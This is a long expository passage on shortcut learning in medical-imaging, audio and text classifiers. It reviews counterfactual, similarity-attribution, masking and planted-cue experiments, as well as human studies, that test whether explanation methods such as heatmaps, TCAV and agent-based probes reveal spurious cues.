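For the second method, DeGrave and colleagues trained a pair of networks, called a CycleGAN, to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. They then compared each image before and after the change, rather than producing a heatmap.

One generator, G, translates a negative image X so that it resembles the positives, and another, F, translates a positive image Y so that it resembles the negatives. Two further networks, the discriminators, learn to tell translated images from real ones, and the generators learn to fool them. With only this objective, G could replace the patient with a completely different one. A second penalty therefore compares each image with the result of translating it there and back:

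L = E‖F(G(X)) − X‖₁ + E‖G(F(Y)) − Y‖₁

The bars stand for the total pixel difference between two images. The penalty encourages the generators to keep features that don't distinguish the classes, such as the shape of a patient's ribs.

To make an X-ray look positive, the generator made both lungs more opaque. Radiologists recognise the disease by this opacity, so the images contained real signs that a network could learn. But the generators also frequently added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and altered the brightness of the image's borders.

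A heatmap that highlights a lung looks the same whether the network responds to a cloudy patch or to the film's exposure, while a translated image shows what changed and in which direction. This matters in medicine because, as *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) points out, the relevant information is often in texture and structure. Translation can also show a difference across the whole image, such as a shift in the patient's position, which a heatmap would break up into scattered highlights.

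The weakness is that a CycleGAN never receives the classifier's output. It learns what separates two collections of images, and a classifier trained on them might use only one of those differences. DeGrave and colleagues therefore gave the translated images to their classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the new class. The researchers concluded that the generators had altered most of the features the classifiers used. The test shows only that the alterations together were enough to change the classification. If a generator adds a marker and clouds the lungs in the same image, either change could be responsible. The evidence that the classifiers used the marker comes from the swaps.

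Later methods include the classifier in the procedure. Mertes and colleagues generate images to change a classifier's prediction. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) does this for photographs and scans of the retina, using the classifier's gradients to guide a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The resulting changes give information about the classifier, but when an image has several, it is still unclear which one mattered. A generator that doesn't use the classifier is still useful because it can reveal cues in a dataset before anyone trains a model on that dataset.

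### Why data from another hospital can miss a shortcut

The drop in AUC on outside data showed that something was wrong with these networks, even without an explanation. DeGrave and colleagues, who published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, argue that testing at a new hospital is not enough, because some shortcuts also work there.

A model that relies on a spurious cue can do well on an external test only if it can recognise the cue in the new images and the cue is associated with the disease there too. For example, if 60% of infected patients and 40% of uninfected patients are men at both the training hospital and the external one, a model that labels every man positive and every woman negative would be right 60% of the time at each. Its external test score would then be mistaken for medical skill.

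DeGrave and colleagues showed that the first condition is easy to meet. They trained networks to predict a patient's sex, and others to predict whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back or back to front. The AUC was at least 0.949 for both tasks, inside and outside the training dataset.

The second condition depends on the data. Front-to-back images made up 40% of the NIH negatives and 26% of the GitHub collection, but 5% of the Spanish negatives and 58% of the Spanish positives. A network that learned from the NIH and GitHub images to associate this view with being uninfected would therefore do worse on the Spanish images, and the external test would reveal this reliance. Patient position differed between positives and negatives in a similar way in both datasets, so a network that relied on it could keep some of its score.

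The external AUC of 0.76 may therefore overstate how well the networks recognised the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of the disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. They found that half of the performance disappeared on outside data, but did not measure how much of the other half came from shortcuts that also worked there.

A perfect association between an image's source and the disease is also hard to correct afterwards. One popular family of techniques trains a network to ignore the source, but here that would also train it to ignore the disease, since the two coincide. Janizek explains in a 2021 news item from the Allen School, the computer science school at the University of Washington, that such techniques work only on weaker associations. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*,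 he and DeGrave advise collecting positive and negative cases from every participating hospital and asking clinicians which cues a model might pick up.

### Shared text in a model trained without diagnoses

Developers with few labelled examples often start from a foundation model that has already learned from a large collection of images without labels for their task. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a small classifier can learn from these representations with only a few hundred labelled cases. A shortcut learned by the foundation model can affect every classifier built on it.

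Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. CLIP learned to match images from the internet with their captions, and PubMedCLIP continued this training on radiology images. The researchers built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations. All 342 positives and 193 of the negatives came from an updated version of the same GitHub collection, and the other negatives were NIH images.

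The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on positives and negatives, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image in the test set correctly. On the GitHub images alone, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly labelled 40% of the uninfected patients as positive. The overall false positive rate was only 14% because it included the NIH negatives. The test set contained just 25 GitHub negatives, so the 40% comes from about ten mistakes. The true rate could plausibly be from about 23% to 59%, and even the low end would be a serious problem in a diagnostic tool.

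Splitting the test set this way requires knowing where each image came from. Kauffmann and colleagues wanted a method that needed neither this knowledge nor a particular diagnostic task, so they asked why PubMedCLIP represented two X-rays as similar. They used BiLRP, which *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced. BiLRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that produced the horse heatmaps.

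The similarity of two images x and x′ is the dot product of their representations, y = Σₘ φₘ(x)φₘ(x′), where φₘ(x) is the m-th number in the representation of x. Since every term is a product of something in one image and something in the other, it makes little sense to give credit to a pixel in one image alone. BiLRP therefore gives a score to each pair of pixels, one from each image:

Rᵢⱼ = Σₘ rᵢ(φₘ, x) · rⱼ(φₘ, x′)

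Here rᵢ(φₘ, x) is the relevance of pixel i to the m-th number, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation. In practice, one computes an ordinary heatmap for each number and each image, multiplies the heatmaps pair by pair, and adds the results. For networks without constant bias terms, the scores of all the pairs add up to the similarity.

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, one that responds to lettering and one that responds to cloudy lungs. The first X-ray scores 3 and 1, and the second scores 2 and 1. Their similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. BiLRP assigns 6 of this to the two pieces of lettering and 1 to the two pairs of lungs. If someone erased the lettering from the second X-ray, the similarity would fall to 1, and the unchanged lettering in the first would no longer contribute anything.

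Real images have too many pairs of pixels to inspect individually, so Kauffmann and colleagues added up the scores over small patches and drew lines between the patches that contributed most. For two pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, the lines mainly connected text-like annotations. PubMedCLIP correctly treated the images as similar, but for the wrong reason. The researchers say this reliance on annotations explains the false positives, since X-rays of infected and uninfected patients in the GitHub collection can have similar annotations.

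This explanation fits, but it is weaker evidence than a marker swap. The GitHub negatives may also have been harder cases for medical reasons. The two example pairs are a tiny share of the 58,311 pairs that 342 positive images form.

The evidence on CLIP itself is better. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the study, reports that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP. This is plausible because text in a picture often helps to match it with a caption. BiLRP showed that CLIP rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues put the logo on every picture in a test with eight kinds of truck, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. The accuracy of classifiers built on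 two foundation models trained without captions hardly changed. The researchers then removed the CLIP channels that responded most strongly to text, and accuracy on the pictures with the logo recovered to 85.0%. Because they changed the foundation model, other classifiers built on it could benefit as well.

They found a different kind of shortcut in factory inspection. A simple detector flagged a product as defective if its photograph differed too much, pixel by pixel, from photographs of flawless products. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found, averaged 0.92 over five kinds of product. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, F1 fell to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. The old method had left fine-grained noise in the photographs, which the detector had counted as part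 of the difference. With smoother photographs, all the differences were smaller, and many defects no longer triggered an alarm.

Ordinary heatmaps gave only a hint of this. They mostly marked the real defects, with some diffuse relevance in the background. Kauffmann and colleagues found the cause by dividing the relevance among spatial frequencies, from broad shapes to fine grain, as well as among pixels. After they blurred the detector's input, F1 was 0.94 with the old method and 0.93 with the new one.

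### Testing for cues that fill the whole image

X-rays have similar cues in their sharpness and contrast, which vary between hospitals with the machine, its settings and the software that processes the image. These properties are present in every part of the image, including the parts that show the disease, so a heatmap can't show whether the model relied on them or on signs of the disease. Cropping out markers and borders doesn't remove these differences.

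Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, tested datasets directly for two cues, sharpness and contrast. They randomly split 46,894 X-rays with no medical findings into two halves, altered the sharpness of one half, and trained a "detective" network to tell the halves apart. The network could learn only sharpness because there was no disease to detect. They trained a second detective on contrast in the same way.

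The researchers then tested each detective model in two ways on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals over the same months. On the original images, the models should be unable to tell infected from uninfected patients, and their AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56 across five network designs. When the researchers altered the sharpness or contrast of the images in one class, the matching detective model separated the classes perfectly.

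The sharpness and contrast detectives distinguished COVID-19 positives from negatives in COVIDx, a public dataset, with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.81 respectively. Neither was trained on COVID-19 labels. On three datasets that medical professionals had assembled, their AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

Zhang and colleagues also trained ordinary COVID-19 classifiers on two of the collections. The one trained on COVIDx got an AUC of 1.00 on its own test set but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the three outside datasets. The one trained on the Henry Ford images got 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on outside datasets. Someone choosing by the internal score would have picked the model that did much worse on outside data. COVIDx may well contain other accidental cues, so the comparison doesn't show that sharpness and contrast caused the whole drop.

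A detector can find only the cue it was trained to find. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that doesn't require guessing the cue in advance, only knowing where the medical evidence should be. The researchers trained networks on a large Spanish collection of chest X-rays to recognise five conditions, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs, and then blacked out parts of the test images. For all five conditions, the networks did better on X-rays with the lungs removed than on X-rays with only the lungs left. A network trained and tested on images with the whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out still reached an AUC of 0.74 on pneumonia.

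This result is suspicious, but more so for some of the five conditions than for others. An enlarged heart lies outside the lungs, and fluid can collect just beyond the mask's edge. The "lungs only" scores rose considerably when the mask left a margin around the lungs. The black areas may also explain some of the poor performance.

### Adding a disease to a real X-ray

Researchers can also add evidence to an X-ray instead of blacking it out. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built *RoentMod*, an editor that takes a real chest X-ray and a short text prompt, such as a request for a mass in the upper right lung, and returns an X-ray of apparently the same patient with that finding. It combines RoentGen, an existing generator of artificial chest X-rays, with a standard image-editing technique, and needs no further training. RoentMod lets the researcher choose what to change, whereas with a CycleGAN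 the researcher has to work out what changed between two images.

Two radiologists checked 800 edited images without knowing the prompts and judged 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight findings, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the images. Cooke and colleagues dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, which were present in only 76% and 70%.

They then added one finding at a time to X-rays with no findings and recorded how four existing models changed their predictions for all six findings. These were general models that look for many conditions, not COVID-19 detectors. In all four, adding one finding changed the predictions for the others. For instance, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia. Even in Ark+, which did this least, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.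 The models seem to have learned that sick patients tend to have several conditions, which is true on average but is no evidence that a particular patient has a hernia.

Some of the changed predictions may have been correct, however, because the editor often enlarged the heart without being asked. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images for most prompts that asked for a different change, and in 92% of the images edited to show fluid in the lungs, where doctors would expect one. The hernia predictions are more convincing evidence of a shortcut because the radiologists rarely saw findings medically unrelated to the prompt.

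The editor may also leave invisible traces. When Zhang and colleagues tested their contrast detective on real X-rays and artificial ones from RoentGen, its AUC was 0.05. It ranked almost all the pairs in reverse order, so it separated the two kinds nearly as well as an AUC of 0.95 would. RoentMod starts from a real X-ray, and Cooke and colleagues found no major differences in the overall distribution of brightness after editing, but they acknowledge that invisible changes could affect the test. Passing X-rays through the editor with a prompt that adds nothing would help separate the effect of the editing from the effect of the disease.

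They also trained a model on NIH X-rays and edited copies of them. It detected fluid in the lungs with an AUC of 0.901 on held-out NIH images, compared with 0.766 for a comparable model trained only on real images. The gain was smaller on the Spanish collection, from 0.762 to 0.796, and detection of lung masses got slightly worse. The new model relied much less on unrelated findings, but it learned the opposite shortcut of underestimating other findings whenever it detected one, because each edited image was supposed to have exactly one.

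## Controlled experiments on whether explanations expose an unknown shortcut

Researchers used heatmaps to discover the text tag on the horse photographs and the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays. These successes don't show how often explanations work, because shortcuts that researchers miss go unreported. Some researchers have therefore planted shortcuts in models and tested whether explanations reveal them to people who don't know what to look for.

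*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations expose a shortcut that the user doesn't already know about. Post hoc explanations, such as heatmaps, are computed for a finished model. The researchers imagined an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. Their experiments used networks that estimated the stage of bone development from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis, or recognised ten breeds of dog.

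### Planting a shortcut and measuring it

The researchers added a cue to the training images of one class only. Depending on the model, the cue was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. A network trained on such images might still ignore the cue, so they measured its dependence with a spurious score. They took images without the cue that the network did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and counted how many the network now assigned to that class:

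score = P(prediction is j with the cue | prediction is not j without it)

Here j is the class that had the cue in training. If a network assigns 200 untagged hand X-rays to stages other than "pre-puberty", and 180 of them switch to "pre-puberty" when someone adds the tag, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class. A "sound" network therefore ignores the planted cues, but it could still have learned other shortcuts from the original images.

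Three measures compare the explanations of flawed and sound networks:

- Known-signal detection is the similarity between the flawed network's explanation of an image with the cue and an ideal explanation that marks only the cue. A high value is good news for someone who already suspects the cue.
- Cause for concern is the similarity between the two networks' explanations of images without the cue. If it is high, a person who sees only such images has no hint that one network is flawed.
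- False alarm is the similarity between the two networks' explanations of images with the cue. If it is high, the sound network can look as if it relied on the cue. A variant compares the sound network's explanation with the ideal one that marks only the cue.

For heatmaps, the researchers measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares how two images look. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Two unrelated natural images score below 0.005.

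### Heatmaps that marked a tag the network ignored

The experiment tested four attribution methods. Gradient heatmaps show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages these heatmaps over 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the sensitivities along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation works backwards through the network and discards negative signals.

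The table gives the results for the tag, as the range over the three tasks.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.51–0.71 | 0.49–0.76 | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Cause for concern | 0.32–0.42 | 0.33–0.41 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.64–0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.46–0.59 | 0.47–0.64 | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 |
| False alarm (against the ideal) | 0.42–0.76 | 0.48–0.73 | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 |

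All four methods marked the tag at least moderately well when the network relied on it, except for two scores just under 0.5 on knee X-rays. But they also marked it when the network didn't rely on it. On the dog photographs, the sound network's Gradient heatmaps resembled the tag-only ideal more closely (0.76) than the flawed network's did (0.71). With the other three methods, the flawed network scored higher on these photographs, but by 0.07 at most. The widest gap in the table was for Integrated Gradients on hand X-rays, where the flawed network scored 0.67 and the sound one 0.46.

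Some of this similarity may be an artefact of SSIM, which rises when two heatmaps are blank in the same places. Even so, without an intervention test, a highlighted tag is poor evidence that a network uses it.

The blurred background was harder to detect, as expected for a cue that resembles sharpness and contrast in X-rays. Known-signal detection was between 0.13 and 0.35, so the heatmaps didn't mark the blur well even for someone who knew about it.

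### Whether "ineffective" follows from the figures

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps do not reveal a tag or stripe that the user doesn't know about. Their cause-for-concern figures, which measure how similar the flawed network's heatmaps of clean images are to the sound network's, are an odd basis for this conclusion. By their own reasoning, a high value would mean that the user has nothing to notice. But three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which on their scale is weak similarity or barely more, so the two networks' heatmaps did look different.

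An engineer might still have been unable to use this difference. Two networks trained from different random starting points may produce different heatmaps even if neither has a shortcut. The researchers trained five networks of each kind and could have compared the sound ones with one another, but they report no such baseline. If two sound networks also scored around 0.37, the tag would not explain the low scores. The engineer also has only one network and no sound copy to compare it with, and a heatmap can differ from a sound network's without looking wrong.

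I​n other words, the conclusion may well be right about the engineer, but the similarity figures neither establish it nor refute it.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticised the measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They made artificial heatmaps for a simple task with drawings of hearts and ovals. One set was ideal, marking the planted stripe or its usual position whenever the flawed network would use it, and another was pure noise. The cause-for-concern value was 0.991 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.996 for the noise, so the measure did not distinguish between them.

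Their alternative replaces the human user with a classifier, which receives an explanation and has to decide whether it came from a flawed network or a sound one. They trained 100 networks of each kind, used 70 of each to train the classifier, and tested it on explanations from the rest. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. There is a neat theoretical reason for using a classifier. If it is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

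loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if flawed and sound networks produce the same distribution of explanations, and 1 if the two never overlap. Since real classifiers fall short of the best possible one, Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one collection of simple shapes and 99% to 100% on another. On the second collection, it did almost as well with images that lacked the cue and came from classes unrelated to it. People saw nothing obviously wrong in those heatmaps. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain a lot of information about unknown shortcuts, but in a form that people can't perceive.

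This is good evidence against the claim that the information is missing, but it doesn't help the engineer much. The classifier learned from 140 networks already labelled as flawed or sound, all with the same planted cue, and anyone who could produce those labels would already know the cue.

### Checking the explanation method itself

Guided Backpropagation scored best on known-signal detection and also highest on cause for concern. One likely reason is that its heatmaps depend more on the image than on the network. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work that found that some methods that alter the backward pass and keep only positive signals ignore the parameters in a network's higher layers. A sanity check can expose this by comparing the network's heatmaps with those from a copy that has random weights.

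Passing a sanity check is only a minimum, so researchers often test faithfulness more directly by deleting the parts of the input that an attribution ranks highest and measuring how far the model's score falls. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a serious problem with this test. In one example, a network classified a piece of program code as containing a security flaw with 100% confidence. Deleting the 20% of words ranked highest by either Gradient or Integrated Gradients lowered that confidence to about 28%, while deleting 20% at random lowered it to 12%. By the test's usual logic, random selection would be the most faithful explanation of the three.

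The network had presumably never seen code with a fifth of its words missing, so its score on such code says little about which words mattered in the original. He and colleagues therefore proposed tests that avoid deletion. In one of them, they train an artificial cue into a network step by step and save copies along the way. For each copy they record P, the probability that the network assigns to the cue's class, and S, the share of the cue that the explanation marks as important. A faithful explanation should mark more of the cue as the network comes to depend on it, so they compute the correlation between the two:

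ρ = cov(P, S) / (σ_P σ_S)

In the image classifier example, the correlation was 0.979 for Gradient heatmaps and 0.607 for LIME, a method that hides random parts of the input and fits a simple linear model to the results. This test is better than deletion, but it measures how well a method tracks an artificial cue, and a method that works for a small patch in an image may not work for a blur.

Explanations can also be deliberately manipulated, so a developer's own heatmaps are weak evidence for an outside auditor. Heatmaps can mislead even without manipulation, as the example of agents playing the video game Pong shows.

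### Concepts and training examples

Heatmaps are not the only post hoc explanations. TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user chooses. The user collects images with and without the concept and trains a linear probe on them, which gives a direction v in the network's internal space, as it did for the rulers and pacemakers in medical images. The sensitivity of class k to the concept is then

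sensitivity = ∇f_k(h) · v

where h is the network's internal activity for an image and f_k(h) is its score for class k. A positive value means that a little more of the concept would raise the score.

For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV to test for the planted cues and six medical concepts, which were regions a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When they tested only the six medical concepts, they found no statistically significant difference between flawed and sound networks. This result is expected if the shortcut leaves no trace in those concepts, but failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than measuring a similarity.

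TCAV can only test for concepts that the user chooses. An extension called ACE is meant to remove this limitation by cutting images into segments and using those as concepts. In a quick test, its segmentation isolated the tag in 25% of the images and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

Training-point ranking explains a prediction by listing the training examples that influenced it most. The influence of training example i on test example t is an estimate of how much the loss on t would change if i counted for more in training:

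I(t, i) = −∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i)

Each ∇ℓ is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss on that example fastest, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. With a single parameter, gradients of 4 and 3 and a curvature of 2 would give −4 × 3 / 2 = −6, so giving more weight to example i would lower the loss on t. Such estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks. Adebayo and colleagues computed them for a linear model that imitated the network and whose outputs correlated with the network's at 0.87.

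If the test image has a tag, the user may notice that the most influential training images have one too. Without a tag on the test image, the user has little to notice, and the ranking can even be falsely reassuring. A common quality measure, the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image, rose in the flawed networks. Since all the tagged training images belonged to one class, a network that matches tags will also match classes.

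### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw predictions from a dog-breed classifier, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious cues.

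The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound model, uninformed | Flawed model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Flawed model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers correctly say that no explanation led uninformed participants to conclusively reject the flawed model, since its median rating never fell below 3. But each kind of explanation did lower that median, from 4 without explanations to 3, a change the researchers mark as statistically significant. Participants with heatmaps or TCAV also rated the sound model higher than the flawed one, while those without explanations did not. Training-point ranking lowered the ratings of both models equally, so it seems to have made people more sceptical in general without helping them tell the two apart.

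No method gave the uninformed group enough grounds to reject the model from the explanation alone, and only TCAV did so for the informed group. Heatmaps and TCAV were still useful if an explanation only has to raise enough doubt for someone to run an intervention test. The study can't show whether participants would have acted on that doubt, because they only gave a rating and could not edit an image to see what happened.

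I wouldn't want to put much weight on single cells of the table either.

 Informed participants who saw no explanations rated the flawed model above the sound one, which is hard to explain except as chance.

People also tend to generalise from the few explanations they see. *ExSum* (2022) points out that someone who says a model relies on a watermark usually means that it would do so in any watermarked image, although a heatmap covers only one image. A participant who sees only untagged dogs could conclude just as confidently that the model does not rely on tags.

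### Clinicians who followed a biased model

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised study in JAMA that tested explanations on people who would use them at work, namely 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read up to nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

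According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the first two cases came without AI to establish a baseline. The next six came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI cases used a reasonably accurate model and three used a systematically biased one. The study randomly assigned 226 participants to receive heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to receive the predictions alone.

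The models had crude biases. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the explanations to be obvious and was surprised that they didn't help.

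| Condition | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, no heatmaps | +2.9 |
| Accurate model, heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no heatmaps | −11.3 |
| Biased model, heatmaps | −9.1 |

With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the study doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. But even a 7.2-point gain would offset only about two thirds of the 11.3-point drop in accuracy that the biased model caused.

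Unlike the engineer, the clinicians were diagnosing patients rather than auditing a model, and they saw only three biased predictions each. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that 66.7% of them did not know that AI could be systematically biased against some groups of patients. A highlighted collarbone is an obvious warning to someone who expects shortcuts, but a busy doctor may take it for a technical quirk. The study was also a web survey rather than a test on a real ward, and its participants were younger than average.

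Later studies have found similar patterns, though few planted a shortcut. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), radiographers and students received heatmaps from a poorly performing model. The feedback helped overall, but when the model was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among radiographers. The heatmaps also made people more likely to be unsure of their diagnosis, which resembles the doubt among the 200 participants.

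*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. In another experiment, 118 people without medical training understood counterfactual images better than heatmaps and trusted them more, but more trust is only an improvement if the model is reliable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently stop people from following wrong advice and sometimes make them trust it more.

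A plain warning may give people some of the help that heatmaps don't. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Making them aware of the risk of error reduced the AI's influence on their decisions. This fits the dog-breed experiment, where the group that rated the flawed model lowest had both a warning and an explanation that named the cue.

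### Letting a program propose the cue

If people struggle because they don't know what to look for, a program might suggest candidate cues. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, used a language model agent for this. The agent proposes a cue, generates or edits images to test it, and records the scores of the vision model under study. Once it reaches a description, it generates new images with and without the cue. If the two sets' scores don't differ enough, it starts another round. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

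The researchers tested the agent on 130 models with planted dependences, such as a bird detector that gave higher scores to birds on beaches. Its descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those from agents that didn't check their own conclusions. It also found that CLIP recognised teachers partly by the classroom, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crosswalks to find pedestrians.

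A harder test used ten models with two cues each. When a model needed both cues at once, the agent found both in 80% of cases. When either cue was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding the first. This matters in practice, because the classifier that recognised horses by a tag could also use hurdles or a rider. The planted dependences were also artificial. The researchers built each model by lowering an ordinary detector's score when a second detector didn't find the cue, so a short phrase could describe every cue.

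Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, studied shortcuts that classifiers learned on their own. They chose five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings, such as applause and laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings with both sounds and another on recordings without the second sound.

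Their method then goes through four steps:

1. Silence short segments of a recording, see how the classifier's output changes, and keep the 10% of segments that matter most.
2. Have six audio-language models describe what they hear in those segments.
3. Have a language model condense the descriptions of 30 recordings into five concepts that are typical of the class.
4. Keep a concept only if at least three of the six audio models led to it.

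Bolaños and colleagues tested the classifiers on recordings without the second sound to find out which shortcuts they had learned. Recall, averaged over the target class and all other classes, fell significantly in four of the five cases. It fell most, from 0.847 to 0.579, for a classifier that had learned to associate liquids with women's speech. The classifier trained on dogs and clocks did not get worse, so it served as a control.

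The method clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts, as "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking". For the fourth, where birds occurred with wind, it produced only "continuous sound", which a person would have to listen to the recordings to interpret. It did not report a clock for the dog classifier, or any of the planted cues for the five classifiers trained without them.

Bolaños and colleagues count this as no false alarms. With only six chances for one, the true rate could still be as high as about 40%. The count also covers only the planted cues. For applause, the classifier trained without laughter yielded "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". The researchers traced the crowd noise to real sounds in the recordings and the beep to music that their editing had cut short, while the "explosion" was misidentified clapping. Someone who didn't know the answer would have had to investigate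 all three, and the method includes no intervention test to distinguish between them.

### Writing the suspected shortcut as a rule

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) includes such a test in its method for text classifiers. The classifiers' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People who write contradictions for such datasets often use words like "never". The odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears, and a classifier can exploit this without comparing the sentences.

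UNMASK first has a language model read examples without their labels and propose surface patterns, each written as a small piece of code that returns true or false for any text. It then runs the code on 5,000 examples and keeps the patterns whose association with a label also holds in a second part of the data. A correlation in the data doesn't prove that the classifier uses it, so two further steps examine the classifier.

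The first looks at examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong, and checks whether the classifier still predicts that label too often. In the second, one language model rewrites the text so that the rule returns false while the correct label stays the same, and another checks the result. The effect of the rewrite is

Δp = p(label | rewritten text) − p(label | original text)

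If the probability of "contradiction" drops from 0.80 to 0.65 when a rewrite removes "never", Δp is −0.15. UNMASK confirms a shortcut if the average drop is large enough and statistically significant. In a manual check, 94 of 100 rewrites kept the correct label.

Of ten candidate patterns, UNMASK confirmed that BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa on six. Both are older language models whose shortcuts researchers already knew well. Neither model depended on one pattern that had an odds ratio of 10.01 in the data. When Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed rules to rebalance BERT's training, its accuracy on sentence pairs designed to make word matching fail rose from about 52% to 65%.

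On film reviews, where the task was to classify sentiment as positive or negative, UNMASK confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this correct, since words like "wonderful" do express sentiment. The test may also have been hard for a pattern to pass, because a rewrite that keeps the sentiment has to express it with different words, which the classifier can also use.

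The confirmed effects are upper limits for each pattern, because the rewrite removes all the patterns that occur in the same text together and can also change other properties of the text. UNMASK also misses any shortcut that cannot be written as an exact rule, such as a general style or topic. Such shortcuts are similar to the blurred background in images, which the heatmaps failed to reveal even to people who knew it was there.

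## A pneumonia risk model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a model that was interpretable by design contained the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The rule matched the data, although doctors would expect the opposite. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which reduced their risk of dying below that of other pneumonia patients. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek medical help sooner.

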